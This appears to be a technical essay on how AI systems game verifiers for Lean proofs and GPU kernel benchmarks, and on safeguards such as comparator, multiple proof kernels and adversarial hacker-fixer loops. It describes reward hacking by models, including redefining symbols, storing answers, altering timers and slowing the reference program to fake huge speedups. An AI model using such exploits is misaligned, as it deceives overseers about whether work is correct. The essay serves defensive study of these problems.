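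In one test, the reference took 16.39 microseconds. The AI-written program took 23.64 microseconds right after compilation, which made it look 44% slower, and 18.45 after ten warm-up runs. Arellano writes that the program was then 12% faster than the reference, but by these figures it was about 13% slower. Keeping the harness on the same core during compilation removed most of the distortion, and the program's time right after compilation fell to 18.89 microseconds.

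This error made the AI-written program look worse. The same error would have favoured the program if the harness had compiled and timed it first, moved to another core, and then timed the reference without a warm-up. Wafer's regular benchmark was less vulnerable because it did 500 warm-up runs.

Random variation can also produce false speedups, especially when a search keeps the best of many results. Suppose 100 programs are exactly as fast as the reference, and each measured speedup has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. The best of the 100 will show a speedup of about 1.13 on average, all of it due to measurement error.

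Li and colleagues took unusual care to avoid this. They gave each program its own GPU and measured it for 30 minutes, alternating with the reference in random order. They repeated the measurement on another GPU of the same type if the speedup was greater than 3 or more than twice the previous record. But repetition does not expose a hidden stream, because the false time is the same on every run and every GPU.

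Telling an exploit from an honest error therefore requires changing one condition of the measurement at a time:

| Change | Likely cause if the speedup disappears |
|---|---|
| Measure again on another processor | Random variation |
| Add warm-up runs, or stay on one processor core | An honest error like Wafer's |
| Wait for all streams before stopping the timer | Work outside the timed stream |
| Keep the reference's output in memory | A leftover answer |
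| Use a new input for every timed run | A stored answer |
| Measure the time from a separate process | An altered timer |

A slow first run can have several causes. Twinkle suggests flagging programs whose first run is much slower than later ones, which would expose stored answers. But Wafer's program also had a slow first run, for an innocent reason. The size of the slowdown helps distinguish the two cases. Wafer's first run was 28% slower, while Twinkle's program took about 25 times as long to compute an answer as to look it up. Reading the submitted code can confirm the cause, since Twinkle's program contained a dictionary of old answers and nothing in Wafer's had caused the move to another core.

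## Which safeguard closes which layer?

Developers have a countermeasure for nearly every trick described so far, but most protect only one layer. For example, a second proof kernel won't catch a wrong theorem statement, and an accurate timer doesn't make a GPU kernel's output correct. For Lean, comparator protects most of the harness.

### How comparator checks a proof

Comparator needs two files. The user writes a challenge file, which contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` in place of the proof. The untrusted party submits a solution file with the same theorem and an actual proof. Lean FRO's *Comparator*, a guide from the organization that develops Lean, lists what happens next:

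1. Comparator compiles the challenge in a sandbox, which limits the files that running code can change.
2. It exports the compiled challenge to text.
3. It compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It compares the two exports. The statement and every definition it depends on must be identical.
5. It lists the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that the user has not permitted.
6. It sends the exported solution through the proof kernel again.

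Comparator works from text because Lean loads compiled files straight into memory, where a corrupted one could do damage.

In May 2025 Rute posted an example on the Lean community's chat server that shows why the definitions have to match as well. One line makes Lean read the plus sign between natural numbers as multiplication. The next "proves" that 1 + 0 = 0, which holds because 1 × 0 = 0. The file compiles, and neither lean4checker nor `#print axioms` reports a problem. Comparator would reject it, because the exported plus sign means addition in the challenge and multiplication in the solution. The same comparison catches a redefined "divides", like the one in Meituan's training run. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the final kernel check also catches submissions that skipped the proof kernel during compilation, for instance by using a debugging option that turns it off.

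The guarantee depends on using comparator correctly. If someone compiles the solution before running comparator, the solution's code can rewrite the challenge file, and comparator may then check the wrong theorem.

Some challenges also leave a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and its author expects "True" or "False". A solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so Lean FRO requires a further check of such solutions, possibly by a person.

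Strict checking is slow, too. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a cloud service for Lean, tested comparator on 1,000 requests from the service's normal traffic. The median check took 95.7 seconds, about 99 times as long as with the service's own lighter checker. The two checkers agreed on all 938 requests with a conclusive result, but ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how either would handle an attack. One machine running at the measured rate of 0.026 checks per second would need about three and a half days for the 8,192 attempts in one round of DeepSeek's training. Developers could reduce this time by running comparator only on attempts that a lighter checker has already accepted.

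### Would comparator have caught the `apply?` fault?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend comparator but cite the `apply?` fault as an example of a problem it does not address, because the fault "operated below the tactic layer". By the steps above, however, comparator would catch the fault. Lean 4.9, the version DeepSeek used, never stored the theorem, so the exported solution would have had no theorem to match the one in the challenge, and comparator would have rejected it. Lean 4.15 does store the theorem, but the list of axioms includes `sorryAx`, so comparator rejects it.

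There is also practical evidence, because *SafeVerify*, which works in a similar way, rejected the miniF2F proof that used the trick. In a discussion started by Rute (2025), *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Niels Voss suggested that the DeepSeek fault may have inspired comparator, because it had led Rute to ask for an official checker.

The remark is right in the narrower sense that Comparator does not repair Lean's front end. A developer who uses an old version and relies only on Lean's error messages is still exposed.

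### Many proof kernels or simpler ones?

Comparator still depends on a proof kernel, which is why the Collatz proof got past it. For untrusted proofs, the Lean manual now recommends the option `--paranoid`, which requires several kernels to accept the proof. Lean comes with five: the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, and the verified kernels con-leche and con-ron.

Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena* is a public test of programs like these. The November 2026 round has 36 entries, including some written in COBOL, TeX and assembly language. Each has to reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones. The official kernel and nanoda accepted no invalid proofs, but nine other entries accepted at least one. Six of those nine accepted the same invalid proof, which involves nested inductive types. The entries may share code, or the rule for these types may be easy to get wrong. Either way, adding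 kernels gives less protection than their number suggests.

Running more kernels doesn't have to take much longer. The official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, con-leche takes 17.0, and the fastest entry takes about one minute.

Con-leche and con-ron also accepted no invalid proofs, but each declined to judge three invalid proofs and six valid ones, including a large development called cedar. Declining is safe, but it means that a verified kernel cannot yet confirm every correct proof.

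Verifying a kernel can also uncover mistakes in other kernels. Carneiro (2026) reports in *Lean4Lean* that trying to prove parts of lean4lean correct led to the discovery of a soundness bug, which Lean's developers have fixed.

De Moura and Paulson disagree about what matters most. In remarks quoted on Openwall (2026), a site for security announcements, de Moura says cases like Collatz are "going to keep happening" because AI systems are so good at exploiting kernel bugs. His remedy is many kernels written by different people. Lean FRO (2026) explains in its slides that a disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would have caught alone. An attacker also needs a way past every kernel in use.

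Paulson wants a smaller kernel and prefers Milner's approach, in which only the kernel can create a theorem. He writes in *Computational Logic* (2017) that this prevents users' own proof-building code from endangering correctness. In Isabelle's main logic, for example, code outside the kernel builds inductive types from simpler notions. A mistake in that code may make the construction fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem. In Lean, the kernel itself implements the rules for inductive types, so a mistake there was enough to prove False.

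The Collatz case supports Paulson's complaint about complexity, since the fault was in this part of the kernel. The evidence on his doubts about second checkers is mixed. Nanoda also accepted the proof, but according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026), only because the proof exploited a separate bug in nanoda. The second kernel therefore made the attack harder but did not prevent it.

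Storing complete proofs also lets users recheck old proofs after developers fix a kernel. In a system that does not store proofs, users have to rerun the code that found them.

The two remedies are compatible, because a simpler kernel can be one of the many that de Moura wants. One entry in the arena, ind-models, seems to come from a project of Breitner's that translates inductive types into simpler constructions before checking them. It gave the right verdict on all 247 tests with an expected answer and took 36.0 minutes on Mathlib, hardly longer than the official kernel.

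### Who checks the statement?

All five kernels would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. The static checkers in the 2026 audit catch some wrong statements but also raise false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cut the warnings on ProverBench from 427 to 277 by filtering them with a language model. They write that the filter kept every confirmed fault. But the best model they tested, Gemini 3.0 Flash, had a recall of 0.86 on the 55 warnings they had labelled by hand, which means it dismissed about six of the 42 real faults.

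GPT-5.2 found most of the errors when it compared Lean statements with the English problems, but most of its flags were false alarms. Its recall, precision and 54.6% accuracy imply that it flagged about 320 of the 552 questions, about 77 of them correctly. A reviewer who checked only the flagged questions would still have to examine more than half of the set, and would miss about seven errors. Because the researchers had chosen problems with known errors, a larger share of the flags would be false in a cleaner collection.

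The model was much better at detecting wrong definitions than mistakes in translating a goal or an assumption. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.54 for definitions and 0.15 for translation errors.

If an author mistypes a variable's name, Lean can treat it as a new variable and still compile the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend switching this feature off so that the typo causes an error. They also recommend stating unsolved problems with `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`, because a prover can cite a theorem that ends in `sorry` as if somebody had proved it.

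People still have to decide whether the statement expresses what they want. For famous problems, they can share that work. Rute proposes standard challenge files for open problems, so that experts can review a statement once and everyone can use it afterwards. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow points out that this doesn't help much with a lemma in a new paper. Nobody has written a trusted version in advance, and an average referee would struggle to confirm that the Lean theorem matches the one in the text.

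### Safeguards for GPU code

GPU benchmarks have no equivalent of comparator, so developers combine several partial measures. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CUDA Agent*, describe a good example, a system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University that trains a model to write GPU kernels. It has five defences against reward hacking. One is to give the agent no web search, so that it has to rely on its local environment. The table lists the other four, with gaps that each would leave if a developer used it alone:

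| Countermeasure | Layer | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| File permissions stop the agent from changing the test and timing scripts | Harness | Submitted code could still alter the timer in memory |
| The harness blocks PyTorch's ready-made neural-network functions | Checker | PyTorch has ready-made operations elsewhere too |
| The output has to be right on five random inputs | Checker | The program may fail at other sizes, or a loose tolerance may hide an error |
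| The timer waits for the processor, warms up, and averages repeated runs | Harness | The program may store an answer if an input repeats |

Dai and colleagues protect the specification by filtering the training tasks. They drop any task whose output is constant or practically the same for different inputs, so a model can't earn a reward by noticing that the answer is always 1.

Their reward scale also limits the damage from a false speedup. A wrong program gets −1, and a correct one gets between 1 and 3. Only programs more than 5% faster than both ordinary PyTorch and PyTorch's compiler get a 3. A false 500-fold speedup therefore gets no more than a real speedup of 10%. But it still gets the maximum, so the scale does not replace a reliable timer.

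A new random input for each timed run makes stored answers useless, provided the program cannot predict the inputs. If the harness always uses the same random seed, the program can work out every input in advance.

Comparing a measured runtime with the hardware's limits can reveal an exploit nobody anticipated. This check is most useful against the enormous speedups that would dominate an average or a search.

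### Attacking the verifier and repairing it

Developers can also look for holes before a model in training finds them. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automate this search with three roles. A hacker model tries to pass a task's tests without doing the task. A fixer model changes the tests to block the exploit. A solver then tries an honest solution, and the loop discards the change if that solution fails. The loop repeats until the hacker finds no new exploits or the budget runs out.

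The hacker can read the test code, which helps it find subtler attacks. On a KernelBench averaging task, it exploited the fact that speedup is a ratio, so slowing the reference raises it. It searched the computer's memory for the reference program and made it do useless multiplications before each timed run. The harness reported a speedup of 93,862. In 49 attempts without access to the test code, a stronger model never used this attack.

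Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. The tasks share one harness, so a repair made for one could protect the others. The final harness tests the reference and the submission in separate processes, waits for all CUDA streams, and uses unpredictable random seeds.

To save time, they used the reference program as the solver. This was a mistake, because the reference never uses the standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code. The fixer blocked that function along with the exploits, and the solver didn't notice. The researchers later had the fixer model relax the excessive rules. They tested both versions on attacks and honest solutions by Gemini 3.1 Pro:

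| Version of the tests | Attacks based on published exploits that succeed | Attacks without hints that succeed | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| Round 5, as the loop left it | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| Round 13, as the loop left it | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 13, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Claude Opus 4.7's success rate when attacking without hints also fell, from 61% to 0%, so a weaker model had helped to build a defence against stronger ones.

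The zeros in the table are limited evidence for two reasons. An attack counted as successful only if the harness reported a speedup of at least 12, so a false speedup of 3 would be recorded as a failed attack. The researchers also generated the attacks once and reused them for every version of the tests, so the final row shows that the repairs stop those attacks, but not that they would stop a model that could adapt to the repaired tests.

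The loop worked less well on Terminal Bench, a collection of varied command-line tasks with less shared test code. On 77 of these tasks, the success rate fell from 39% to 17% for attacks without hints and from 50% to 39% for attacks based on published ideas. The share of honest solutions that the tests accepted also fell, from 76% to 65%. For example, one repaired test rejected correct solutions that legitimately changed the mathematical objective.

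### Do false passes move when a layer closes?

Exploits move within the harness. Zhong and colleagues' hacker was still finding new ones when the KernelBench run ended after 14 rounds. Meituan's old harness compared theorem statements, so its prover changed the surrounding text instead. Repairing the reward reduced the share of proofs flagged for this from 71% to 29%.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) shows on a small scale why a partial repair can help less than it appears to. Ray tested a deliberately faulty checker for tool calls, which are structured commands that a language model sends to other software. The checker accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls at first, 62 after four repairs, and none after a fifth. The first four repairs made false passes about seven times rarer on these calls, but a search that keeps whatever scores well would concentrate on the 62 still accepted.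 In another of Ray's experiments, one round of such a search raised the share of generated cases that fooled the faulty checkers to 100%, from between 51% and 89%.

Ray also reports that the gap between reward and correctness disappears when the search uses a strict checker. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same checker was used to measure correctness, so any fault in it would not have shown up in the results.

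It is harder to establish whether false passes move from one layer to another, because neither these before-and-after figures nor KernelGuard's break down the remaining false passes by layer. For Lean, the structure of the checks gives good reason to expect that they do move. A prover checked by comparator can gain nothing by hiding an error message or redefining a symbol, so the remaining targets are the statement, the proof kernels, and comparator with its sandbox. A wrong statement is the easiest to exploit, since it requires only an ordinary valid proof.

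### A wager on comparator

In September 2026 two people who work with formal methods, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on whether a flawed proof will get past both comparator and human experts. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and they take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or an exploit of a fault in Lean. The loser pays a charity the winner chooses.

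Max expects models trained on Lean to cheat, and also draws on experience in computer security, where attackers have repeatedly broken assumptions that seemed safe. The Rowhammer attack, for example, changes data in a memory chip by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells. A proof could likewise contain an innocent-looking command with a side effect that no reviewer thinks to check.

Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms, also expects more soundness bugs and more cheating, but thinks experts would spot the deception quickly. Experts can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that gets past a kernel is unlikely to look normal in all of them. The malformed definition in the Collatz proof, for example, causes an error if someone writes it as ordinary source code and compiles it. Code that interferes with Lean also has to call a few distinctive functions, which a text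 search can often find. Comparator's exported text cannot run code, so experts can study it safely.

The Collatz proof shows how much the wager depends on its wording. Nobody reduced the proof to a proof of False within 48 hours, but Max does not count it as the kind of deception the wager is about, because anyone who reviewed it could tell it was cheating. The terms also require only that the proof pass comparator, without specifying which kernels comparator should use. A false proof that passes only the official kernel is a much weaker result than one that also passes con-leche, which Lean did not yet include when they made the bet.

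Thomas's reasons are strongest against kernel exploits and hidden metaprograms. He acknowledges saying little about mistakes in the trusted statement, and he worries about exploits buried in very large proofs. Max's best chance is probably a long development with a slightly wrong definition. Such a proof would contain no suspicious code, every kernel would accept it, and reviewers would have only 48 hours to read thousands of lines of new definitions.
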